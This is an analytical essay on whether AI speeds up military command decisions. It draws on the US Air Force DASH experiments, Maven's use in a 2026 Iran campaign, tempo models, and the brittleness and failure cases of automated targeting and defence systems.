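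Advocates tend to present the case for speed as a single claim. In Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, it is that the side with the faster decision cycle "can effectively lap the slower decision-makers". The claim rests on four premises:

- Machines shorten staff work.
- Staff work is what holds up the action.
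- A shorter cycle than the enemy's brings an advantage.
- The quality of decisions holds as the pace rises.

People often cite evidence for one of these as evidence for all four. The experiments below mostly concern how long staff work takes and, to a lesser extent, its quality.

### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published more figures on this than most armed forces. They come from a series of events called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), three of which it held in Las Vegas in 2025. For each event, software teams had about two weeks to build tools for one small part of command work. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from radar screens, tried the tools in a simulated battle.

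The tools in DASH-1 had to work out which actions, such as attack, rescue or resupply, were possible, permissible and desirable for a given unit or object. Four companies and a military team took part. American and Canadian battle managers first ran a scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an article by the Air Force's own public affairs staff, reports that average decision time fell sevenfold when people worked with the software. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the humans had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with a similar error rate.

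Everyone worked without the software first, so part of the improvement may come from practice, and Henley mentions no comparison group that ran both scenarios unaided. Practice is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gain, though. The measured time also included the people's work as well as the software's, which is an advantage over some later results.

DASH-2, in July 2025, dealt with matching effectors to targets, the step that the port's two interceptors illustrated. It produced the most quoted number of the series, reported in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), which described the software as "about 400 times faster" than human staff. Major General Robert Claude had told reporters that people made three plans in about 16 minutes and the software made ten in roughly eight seconds. The reporter compared throughput, 1.25 plans a second against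 one every 320 seconds, which gives a ratio of 400. The wait for a set of plans fell by a factor of 120, from 960 seconds to 8, and the rest of the ratio comes from the software making ten plans instead of three.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, gives another set of figures in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). He says the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster and produced thirty times as many solutions.

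| Figure for DASH-2 | What it compares | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 400 times | Plans per second, software against people | Throughput, before anyone checks the plans |
| 120 times | 8 seconds against 16 minutes for a set of plans | Latency of the drafting step |
| 16 times | Ohlund's figure for recommendations, without a stated baseline | Probably latency |
| 30 times | Number of solutions produced | Volume of output |

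An airman who took part told DefenseScoop that the unaided process took about 10 minutes, not 16, so the human baseline also varied. None of these figures measures the time until a person had chosen a workable plan.

Generating many options is a mixed benefit. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A commander normally carries out only one, so the extra options help only if the software puts the good ones near the top. The tools did rank their suggestions by the commander's intent.

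Some of the plans would not have worked. Claude's example, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, was a proposal to use infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, when clouds can hide the target's heat from the seeker. An error like that is harder to spot than an absurd one, because the weapon, the aircraft and the target all look reasonable on a list. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) nevertheless describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both can be true, because people under pressure also make unworkable plans. But at the same error rate, a tool that produces more plans also produces more bad ones. One tool's recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time, and at that rate 300 options for one problem would include about 90 bad ones. Ohlund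 said that fixing one algorithm would have raised the figure above 90 per cent.

In DASH-3, in September 2025, British, Canadian and American operators had an hour to plan whole courses of action for problems that ranged from an air strike to protecting a disabled ship. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people typically took around 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software could produce a plan in under a minute, and the best software reached 97 per cent. Ohlund described the gain as "up to 90% faster". If he meant 90 per cent less time, 19 minutes would become nearly two, not under one, so the percentage is best treated as approximate.

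The 97 per cent figure is for the best of several tools, while the 48 per cent figure is for typical human work. A fair comparison would match the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. Ohlund gave other reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the operators' normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents and data. People forgot or misremembered this material under stress, but the better tools did not. The company behind the winning tool had also put a lot of work into preparing the material, including reformatting the spreadsheets and converting the written guidance.

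DASH-3 tested how the tools handled weather, the problem in Claude's example, less thoroughly than the 97 per cent accuracy figure suggests. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff introduced effects such as closed airfields by hand. The figure therefore doesn't show whether the tools had stopped proposing weapons unsuited to cloud. However, Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations (invented facts in a model's output), and a lieutenant who had been sceptical came to regard some of the plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her crew a starting point.

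Participants told Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, that they would love to have the tools tomorrow, according to Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. He also said that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps toward an executable plan. If all 13 took equally long, removing one would save less than 8 per cent of the time.

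The Air Force began to address this in May 2026 with a larger event, MASH, in which three tools from different companies worked in sequence. The first identified possible actions, the second matched effectors to them, and the third built a full plan that included supporting aircraft and other help. A captain quoted in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking the week before, but completed five or six in about the same time with the software.

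That is one officer's recollection, and his team had had another week of practice by then. When Ohlund described "initial trends" in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), he said the data analysis was still under way. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, which covers a further sprint reported in September 2026, gives no figures for speed or accuracy. Still, the captain's five- or sixfold gain is close to the sevenfold gain in DASH-1. Both figures are for people and software working together on a task, so factors of this size are a better guide to what a headquarters might gain than factors of 120 or 400.

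Some of the time saved in use is spent earlier, on preparation. This matters most for small units, which have little warning and no data engineers. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army prototype that lets a squad or platoon leader simulate a plan on a digital copy of the actual terrain. The software can also generate its own plans using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error for rewards. For example, it gains 5 points for killing the enemy squad and loses 5 for losing its own. Such training can take hours, days or weeks, and it has to start again for new ground, a new enemy or a new task. Corbett limits it to six hours on a single desktop computer, in a scenario with about ten soldiers on each side and no vehicles, artillery or aircraft. A planned study with human participants is meant to test whether the tool saves leaders any time.

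### Maven in exercises and in Iran

The most quoted figure about Maven is for staffing rather than time. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the team that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps did so with roughly 20 people, while the earlier team had more than 2,000.

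Probasco claims that the corps performed as well with 20 people as the 2003 team did with 2,000, which does not imply a hundredfold gain in speed, and names no measure of performance. The 2003 team worked in a war, whereas the corps was holding exercises that began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. The evidence comes from unattributed interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, and from watching one development exercise. The smaller staff would be valuable even without any gain in speed, because 20 people are far easier to move and hide than 2,000. Army leaders also hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one.

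Much of the time saved comes from gathering data faster, according to Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven. In CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, he recalls that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Even if software eliminated the gathering, the analysis would still take 3 per cent of the original time, so faster gathering alone could make the work at most about 33 times faster.

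Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, used Maven on a much larger scale. Published accounts mix several counts that should be kept separate, since a target may be proposed but not approved, approved but not struck, or struck several times. CSIS writes that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) also gives a figure of roughly 1,000 for that day, but it counts targets that the US command generated and prioritised with Maven and Claude, the language model inside Maven. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* puts the number of targets struck in the first 38 days at more than 13,000.

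| Stage | What a count means here | Figures for the Iran campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Software or analysts put the target on a ranked list | About 1,000 in the first 24 hours (Kane and Chaudhry) |
| Approved | Someone with authority permitted an attack | None in these accounts |
| Struck | US forces attacked the target | More than 1,000 in the first 24 hours (CSIS), more than 13,000 in 38 days (Arms Control Association) |
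| Result confirmed | Someone checked what the attack did | None in these accounts |

The two first-day figures are consistent if nearly every proposed target was struck, or if many of those struck came from older lists. Some writers may also use "generated" and "struck" loosely. The missing number of approvals matters more, because without it outsiders cannot tell how many proposals people rejected.

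The average over the 38 days was about 340 targets a day, or one every four minutes, which is a third of the first day's pace. Staffs can spend months preparing plans for an opening day, and many of the targets in Iran could not move. The Arms Control Association counts 1,450 targets in the industrial base, for example. A factory may have been on a target list for a year before it was struck, so the figures show high throughput but give almost no information about latency.

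Estimates of how much Maven contributed differ widely. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry put the tempo at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The two comparisons can't use the same measure, because that would mean US forces did more in 2003 than was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry also cite 5,000 targets in a single day, from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. That is nearly fifteen times the campaign's daily average, so it is probably the number of targets the system can process, not the number attacked.

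IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports another figure, an official claim that xAI's model Grok helped with 2,000 strikes in 96 hours. The claim was made in an environmental lawsuit about gas turbines at an xAI data centre, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*. The government wanted to keep the turbines running and submitted sworn testimony from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, to show that military operations depended on them. Sworn testimony carries weight, but the government also had a reason to make Grok's role sound large.

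Craig Jones, a lecturer at Newcastle University who studies war, told Fortune (2026) that the pace would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, quoted by RTÉ, said that AI tools can reduce processes that take hours or even days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. His claim about speed is plausible for searching and sorting data, but it covers single processes, not the whole chain. A speaker on a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, said all 13,000 strikes were conducted "with AI assistance", which could mean anything from finding a target to summarising a report about one.

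Usage figures are more precise, but they measure how much the systems are used rather than what they achieve. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, a Pentagon spokesperson says Maven's classified use rose 89 per cent from one month to the next. Peak daily use of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes, rose 4,425 per cent to about 20 billion. The Pentagon gave no examples of what this use produced in Iran.

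There is even less evidence about the quality of the campaign's targeting. Critics blamed over-reliance on AI for targeting errors, and the first day's strikes killed at least 175 people at a school, reportedly because of out-of-date intelligence. Stanley answered that humans and machines both make mistakes and that a good combination would make fewer. He may be right, but the count of 13,000 targets includes the mistakes. Without error rates for this campaign and an earlier one, nobody can check whether quality was maintained.

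### Where the minutes go

Even if staff work becomes much faster, the whole chain may speed up only modestly. In an air strike, for example, sensors might need 10 minutes to find and confirm a target, staff work might take 30, approval 5 and the weapon's flight 15.

| Step | Minutes at first | Staff work 100 times faster | Approval removed as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Staff work | 30 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
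| Approval | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Flight | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 60 | 30.3 | 25.3 |

Making half of the process a hundred times faster makes the whole about twice as fast. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel computers in 1967. If a step takes up a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of:

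1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

With f at 0.5 and s at 100, the overall speedup is 1.98. Infinitely fast software would raise it to 2. Making the software four hundred times faster instead of a hundred would save less than 14 seconds of the remaining half hour.

Removing the human approval saves 5 minutes. Moving the launcher to halve the flight time would save 7.5 minutes and still let the officer approve the strike. On these numbers, a commander who wants a faster strike should first consider where the sensors and launchers are.

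Approval can take more than 5 minutes if many cases arrive together. An officer who averages 5 minutes per case can handle 12 an hour. If cases arrive at random and some take longer than others, the average time from arrival to decision in the standard queueing model is one hour divided by the difference between 12 and the number arriving per hour. With 6 cases an hour that is 10 minutes, and with 11 it is an hour. Above 12, the queue never clears. The first day in Iran averaged about 42 targets an hour, so giving each its own 5-minute approval would have required at least four officers.

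This is the best argument for treating approval as a bottleneck, and it is based on throughput rather than latency. Removing approval is not the only solution. With 11 cases an hour, adding a second officer to the same queue cuts the average time from an hour to a little over 6 minutes. An armed force creates the queue itself if it buys software to multiply its proposals without adding officers to approve them.

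In missile defence, the attacker sets the deadline. A ship's radar may not detect a missile skimming the waves until it comes over the horizon, about 28 kilometres away. At 700 metres per second, the missile arrives in 40 seconds. To destroy it 7 kilometres out, the ship has to hit it within 30 seconds of detection. An interceptor flying at the same speed takes 10 seconds to travel that far, so it has to launch within 20 seconds of detection. If the radar takes 8 seconds to form a reliable track and the launcher takes 4 to fire, 8 seconds remain to identify the missile, choose an interceptor and approve the launch.

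An officer who takes 15 seconds over that decision loses the ship's chance to fire. In the air strike, 15 seconds would be 0.4 per cent of the hour. The case for automatic defence against missiles therefore gives very little support to automatic approval of strikes on buildings, although advocates sometimes use it that way. The port in the earlier example lies in between. An officer there has four minutes, which is enough to make a real decision if the software has prepared it well.

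### A shorter cycle than the enemy's

The value of striking half an hour sooner depends on what the enemy can do in that time. A bridge will still be there half an hour later. A mobile missile launcher that fires and leaves after 40 minutes escapes a strike that takes 60 minutes, but not one that takes 30.3. If it leaves after 20 minutes, it escapes both, as well as the 25.3-minute strike without human approval. The benefit of speed therefore comes in jumps, when the chain becomes shorter than the time a target is exposed.

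Launchers stay in place for varying lengths of time. Suppose their stays average 40 minutes and follow an exponential distribution, in which short stays are common and a few are very long. The chance that a launcher is still there after t minutes is then e^(−t/40). That is 22 per cent for the 60-minute chain, 47 per cent for the 30.3-minute chain, in which software has cut the staff work, and 53 per cent if approval is removed as well. Faster staff work therefore doubles the chance of catching a launcher, which is a serious military gain, while removing approval adds only about six percentage points. These figures assume that the enemy doesn't respond, but crews that lose launchers will learn to leave sooner. If the average stay drops to 20 minutes, the chance for the 30.3-minute chain falls back to 22 per cent.

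The evidence for whole armies is mostly theoretical. *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled, Command and Control* (2021) limits Boyd's claim about the faster loop to cases where all else is equal between the opponents, including how accurate each side's information is and how well each side understands it. The paper also discusses a criticism by Berndt Brehmer, a Swedish researcher on command, that the simple loop leaves out the delays within a real command system and so makes speed look like the aim. His own version includes those delays.

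*Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling* (2023) combines two older models. The first, Lanchester's equations from the First World War, makes each side's losses depend on the other's strength. The second describes oscillators that pull one another into step, with each oscillator representing a person or unit going round a decision loop. The combined equations give an advantage in the fighting to the side that is ahead in the loop. Such a model is useful for exploring how delays spread through an organisation, but it can't show that being ahead wins battles, because it assumes the advantage from the start.

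Advocates would add that tempo involves far more than strikes. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, John Brennan and Adarsh Kulkarni imagine two armies that have each lost much of their strength overnight. In their scenario, the side that can assemble a new battalion from the remnants in one hour instead of eight has the immediate advantage. A commander still decides slowly which leader and units to combine, and software then sends out the personnel, medical and supply data at once. This division of work is sensible, and messages and records may be the bottleneck in such a task. However, the one hour is a goal rather than a measurement, and both men worked for Scale AI, a company that sells AI to the US government.

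Another reason for automation is that planning is getting harder for human staffs. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) point out in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that forces move faster and that sensors and weapons reach further, so a staff has to plan for a larger area. A force might then need software just to keep its present pace. They also acknowledge that secrecy makes it hard to judge how mature any country's planning system is. The same secrecy hides the enemy's cycle time, which a force would need to know to tell whether its own is faster.

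### Ammunition, aims and the use of saved time

Sceptics accept that software can speed up staff work but doubt that slow staff work was what limited the war. A force can choose targets faster than factories can replace its weapons. At the Iran campaign's average of about 340 targets a day, with one weapon for each, a stock of 5,000 precision weapons would last about 15 days. Doubling the pace would empty it in just over a week. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that the war revealed a need for better ways to plan against a 90-day picture. In such planning, accuracy matters more than whether an answer takes eight seconds or a day.

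Speed can also leave a force worse off when it is pursuing the wrong aim. In the Marine Corps story, software that ranked targets for the captain's original mission would only have sped up a mission that the enemy column had made pointless. A daily count of targets struck has the same weakness as a measure of success, because it rises whether or not the strikes advance the leaders' aims in the war. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that as AI tools become routine they risk "trading out human consideration for a need of speed".

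Advocates should worry more about Kane and Chaudhry's argument that adopting AI models too quickly undermines the speed they are meant to provide. Since January 2026, Pentagon policy has required the department to adopt the newest models within 30 days of their release. That leaves little time to find out how each one fails, and operators learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has mapped. They then work around it and lose the time it was meant to save.

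Advocates mainly reply that faster staff work gives people more time to think. Frost told the Dayton Daily News that leaders could explore a problem instead of trying to solve it in the heat of the moment. Ohlund wants computers to go through every possible combination of forces so that the staff can give the general better options. In the air strike, if the staff spent 10 of the 29.7 minutes it saved on checking the target again, the chain would take 40.3 minutes, still a third less than before, and the check might reveal that a map was out of date.

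That depends on whether commanders use the saved time to examine each target more carefully or to process more targets. The Army leaders' goal of 1,000 decisions an hour suggests they want to process more targets.

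## Brittleness: failure outside the expected conditions

The organisers of the DASH experiments chose the scenarios and supplied the data, and a staff can spend months preparing the first day of a campaign. Speed figures from such settings show how well a network works in conditions its builders expected. A brittle system loses much of that performance when the conditions change. The Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes Missy Cummings, a researcher and former US Navy aviator, who writes that brittle AI cannot "generalize or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions".

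A program that recognises tanks in drone video is brittle if it gets 98 per cent of pictures right in clear weather but 30 per cent in snow. Brittleness is easy to confuse with unreliability, fragility and a lack of resilience. If the program gets one picture in ten wrong in any weather, it is unreliable, but a commander can allow for a constant error rate. If the drone's camera cracks on a hard landing, the drone is fragile, meaning that physical damage easily disables it. If the unit then has no spare camera and nobody who can do the job with binoculars, the unit lacks resilience, because it cannot recover.

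A program can have high average accuracy and still be brittle. If it fails only on pictures taken in snow, and snow falls on one day in twenty, it still gets about 95 per cent of pictures right over the year. That figure is a poor guide to how well the program will work for a unit fighting in January, when snow is more common.

### One classifier in new conditions

A classifier is a program that sorts its input into categories, such as tank or lorry. It learns from labelled examples and works on new pictures to the extent that they resemble those examples. Statisticians call a mismatch between the examples and the new pictures distribution shift. For instance, a classifier that has learned to recognise tanks partly by the churned mud behind them may fail when the tanks drive on asphalt.

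In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental program. The program performed well with a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from a second sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, and its accuracy fell to about 25 per cent. The viewing angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the test doesn't show which caused the drop. Military Times has since described the 25 per cent as accuracy in "real conditions", but Simpson was talking about an experiment.

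He was more worried that the program's confidence score was still 90 per cent. A confidence score usually compares only the categories the program was trained on. A picture unlike anything in the training data can still match "missile" better than "lorry" and so get a high score. If an officer had checked only the detections scoring below 80 per cent, most of the mistakes would probably have gone unchecked.

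Simpson blamed the training data. Makers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians, but nobody can easily photograph Russian or Chinese air-defence missiles from every angle and in every season. Developers therefore generate artificial pictures from real ones. This probably helps with changes they can foresee, such as a new viewing angle, but much less with a camouflage pattern they have never seen.

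Figures for software in service are rarer. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that human analysts in the XVIII Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, and that Maven's rate could fall below 30 per cent in snow. The developers may have retrained the software since then. Snow also makes tanks harder for people to see, so a fair comparison would need the analysts' rate in snow.

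Language models that write plans can do worse when a problem is reworded in ways that would make no difference to an ordinary planning program. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 per cent of puzzles about stacking blocks, but 52.8 per cent when they replaced the ordinary words with unrelated ones and left the logic unchanged. Newer models do better. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning tasks as LAMA, an established conventional planner. Disguising the names still lowered the scores of every language model they tested, though less than in earlier studies. A military staff still can't tell in advance which unfamiliar wording or situation will make a model perform worse.

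Kane and Chaudhry also cite HalluLens, a benchmark published in April 2025. Leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of its short factual questions, and to up to 94 per cent of questions about things that did not exist. If an officer mistypes the number of an enemy battalion, such a model may well describe the strength and location of a unit that has never existed. HalluLens tests what models answer from memory, so a current model that has to look units up in a database should do much better, though its answers would then depend on the database.

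### Rare targets and false alarms

A classifier can also become much less useful in the field without becoming less accurate. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 vehicles in a region are missile launchers, and a classifier detects 95 per cent of the launchers but raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the other vehicles. It produces 95 true alerts and 495 false ones, so only about 16 per cent of its alerts are correct.

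On a training range, half of the vehicles might be launchers. Among 10,000 vehicles there, the same classifier would produce 4,750 true alerts and 250 false ones, so 95 per cent of its alerts would be right. In the field, about five in six alerts will be false, and soldiers who learned on the range to trust them will usually be wrong. A test report should therefore state how common the targets were in the test and how common they are likely to be in the war.

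A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. If it has the same error rates and checks all 590 alerts, it confirms about 90 launchers and repeats about 25 false alarms, so 78 per cent of the alerts from both sensors are right. But both sensors may make the same mistake, for example if a lorry carrying long pipes looks like a launcher in daylight and in infrared.

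Two sensors that are each wrong 5 per cent of the time are both wrong in 0.25 per cent of cases if their errors are independent. If half of each sensor's errors come from a shared cause, both are wrong in about 2.6 per cent of cases, ten times as many. Among the 10,000 vehicles, the two sensors would then share about 254 false alarms instead of 25, and only 27 per cent of the alerts raised by both would be right. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several parts fail together because they share a fault, a data source or a supplier.

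### One wrong label in a network

A network can spread an error that would otherwise have stayed in one machine. Suppose a friendly drone with a broken transponder flies home, low over the sea, to the port with two interceptors.

1. The ship's software labels the drone a cruise missile, with a probability of 0.7.
2. The hill battery receives the track with its label. If its software starts from even odds and counts the label as new evidence as well as the ship's original report, the probability rises to about 0.84, although no sensor has looked at the drone again.
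3. The drone appears to be heading for the fuel depot, so the optimiser assigns it one of the two interceptors.
4. The software checks the interceptor's path against a map of friendly aircraft. The map relies on transponders, so it doesn't show the drone, and the check passes.
5. The officer sees a hostile track with two sources behind it and approves the launch.

The interceptor destroys the drone, and the system records a success. If developers later use that record as training data, the software learns to repeat the mistake.

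If each of five steps is right 98 per cent of the time and errors are independent, all five are right about 90 per cent of the time. That calculation would not have predicted the mistake about the drone, because the errors there were linked. The hill battery counted the ship's evidence twice, and the map check failed to catch the mistake because it relied on the same broken transponder. Richard and colleagues write that an error in a network of AI agents gains authority from each agent that passes it on. In one of their scenarios, software keeps a group of ships' map up to date across watches. At each handover it presents its inferences together with the sensors' observations, and the relieving officer cannot tell them apart.

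American forces probably struck a school on the first day of the Iran campaign, and nobody had corrected the site's record in time. The military had missed a note identifying the site as a school, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and pass any mismatch to a person. This is a good check because Google's map doesn't come from the military database and so is unlikely to share its errors.

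### Perrow's two conditions

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained in *Normal Accidents* (1984) why such chains of small failures can defeat the safeguards against them. His main case was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, but the operators misread a control-room light and thought the valve was shut. The light showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. The operators acted on their mistaken belief and made the accident worse.

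Perrow argued that accidents of this kind are bound to happen eventually in systems that have both complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Coupling is tight when steps follow each other so quickly or rigidly that nobody can stop the process and think. A nuclear plant meets both conditions. A university has complex interactions, but there is usually time to fix a mistake in one department, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple enough to understand.

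The port's air defence also meets both conditions. The drone's transponder affected both the label and the safety check, a link few people would notice on a diagram, and the officer had at most four minutes. Automation that removes waiting time between steps tightens the coupling. In the Marine Corps story, the captain had time to send a sergeant to look for a missing company, but with a faster network he might not have.

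Perrow's critics point to organisations that run dangerous systems for years with few accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied US aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck. They attributed the carriers' safety to constant training, overlapping checks and the freedom of junior sailors to halt operations. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because there is no agreed measure of complexity or coupling. It is still a good guide to where trouble may start, and the carrier studies suggest that a force can reduce the risk if it devotes time and people to doing so.

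### Accidents and outages

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March a Patriot battery near Kuwait's border with Iraq hit a British Tornado returning to base and killed its crew of two. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported several causes in 2004.

The Patriot computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. Its criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types from around the world, not only those Iraq might have had. The Tornado did not answer the battery's coded identification query, probably because of a power fault. The battery also lacked the codes for one of the identification modes, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had no direct link to the battalion headquarters. The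 crew had about a minute to decide. They might well have held fire if the Tornado's transponder had worked or if they had had a direct link to headquarters.

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy Hornet. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre describes a false ballistic-missile track on the Patriot system, possibly caused by interference between Patriot radars close together. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as a launcher was ready, without a separate order.

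The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, during which coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, or about 4,500 per engagement. The launcher example had 99 harmless vehicles for each launcher, so Patriot crews faced a much harder version of the same problem. The Army had designed the system for heavy missile attacks and trained crews to trust its software. With roughly 60 Patriot units watching so many friendly aircraft, even a very rare error was likely to occur.

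The US Navy's autonomous boats had two accidents in tests off California in 2025. On 23 June, according to DefenseScoop, an unmanned vessel overturned the support boat that was towing it. Reuters reported in August that the vessel, made by BlackSea Technologies, had suddenly accelerated and thrown the support boat's captain into the water. In July, one drone boat stalled, and another from a rival manufacturer hit it while officials were trying to fix a software fault. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the first boat as adrift and the second as approaching at high speed.

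A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents combined software failures with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Such communication faults appear only when the systems are connected. The Pentagon has since paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied software for some of the vessels. L3Harris stands by its product.

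In August 2025, a worldwide failure of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, left two dozen unmanned vessels idle off California for almost an hour. *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026) reported the incident, citing internal Navy documents and a person familiar with the matter. Starlink can lose many of its nearly 10,000 satellites and keep working, but the satellites depend on shared systems on the ground. SpaceX blamed a worldwide outage in July on a failure in the software that runs its core network.

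The documents also describe trouble during tests in April, when there was no worldwide outage. Controlling several boats and flying drones at once took so much data that Starlink struggled to keep a steady connection. A Navy safety report found that it "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load" and criticised radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat. A test with one boat would probably have gone well, because the unexpected condition was the number of vehicles.

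Bryan Clark, an autonomous warfare expert at the Hudson Institute, thinks the Navy should accept the risk of outages because Starlink is cheap and available nearly everywhere. That is reasonable if the boats can do something useful without Starlink, but these boats could not, at least in the test.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) objects to the common practice of discussing such cases together as failures of AI, arguing that the problems of one type of military system often do not apply to another. The cases here support that argument.

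| Case | What failed | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| US Air Force test, disclosed in 2021 | Recognition from a new angle and with several missiles | A trained classifier made the errors |
| Patriot, 2003 | Missile criteria, identification, communications, a false track | None in the modern sense: automatic software followed fixed rules |
| Navy drone boats, 2025 | Communication between programs, and human error | Autonomy software steered the boats, but Reuters does not report a failure of a trained model |
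| Starlink outage, August 2025 | The satellite link | None |
| School in Iran, 2026 | A database record, and a note that people missed | AI helped choose targets in the campaign, but the known error was in the data |

The OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025) labels the boat accidents AI-related. Software generated that summary, and the OECD does not present it as its own view. Whether a failure is AI-related affects the remedy, since better training data might have helped the Air Force classifier but would not have helped the boats without a link.

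The Navy has continued with unmanned vessels, and in October 2026 its second-ranking officer wanted a more visible role for them as a medium-sized one deployed for the first time (Seck, 2026, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*). Manufacturers now advertise tests under poor conditions. MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* (2026) reports that two boats from the shipbuilder HII completed trials that included degraded environments. A trial by HD Hyundai and Anduril lasted about three and a half hours and included emergency responses to system failures (The Maritime Executive, *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy*). Both accounts come from the companies, and neither reports how often the boats failed.

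### What testing can establish

Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Suppose a network depends on 20 conditions, such as the weather, a transponder or a radio link, and each can be good or bad. They combine in 1,048,576 ways. At ten minutes a run, testing all of them once would take about 20 years.

Testers therefore choose their runs carefully. As few as eight runs can include every combination of any two of the 20 conditions, which works well if most faults need only one or two conditions to appear. But the Tornado shootdown involved broad missile criteria, a silent transponder, a missing link and very little time. Eight runs chosen to cover pairs could easily have missed that combination. Richard and colleagues note that nobody has validated the assumption that most faults need only a few conditions for networks of AI agents.

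Test results also apply only to the conditions tested. After 300 independent runs without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. In the 2021 case, 300 runs without a failure using the slanted view would not have measured the failure rate for the view from above.

AI agents make testing harder because the system can change during use. An agent with a memory can act differently after a month even though nobody has altered its software, so the usual rule of retesting after a declared change never applies. An agent also chooses its own sources, so the tester does not fully control what it reads. Each step an agent takes depends on the one before, so two staffs that give the same planning agent the same problem may receive different plans even if neither makes a mistake.

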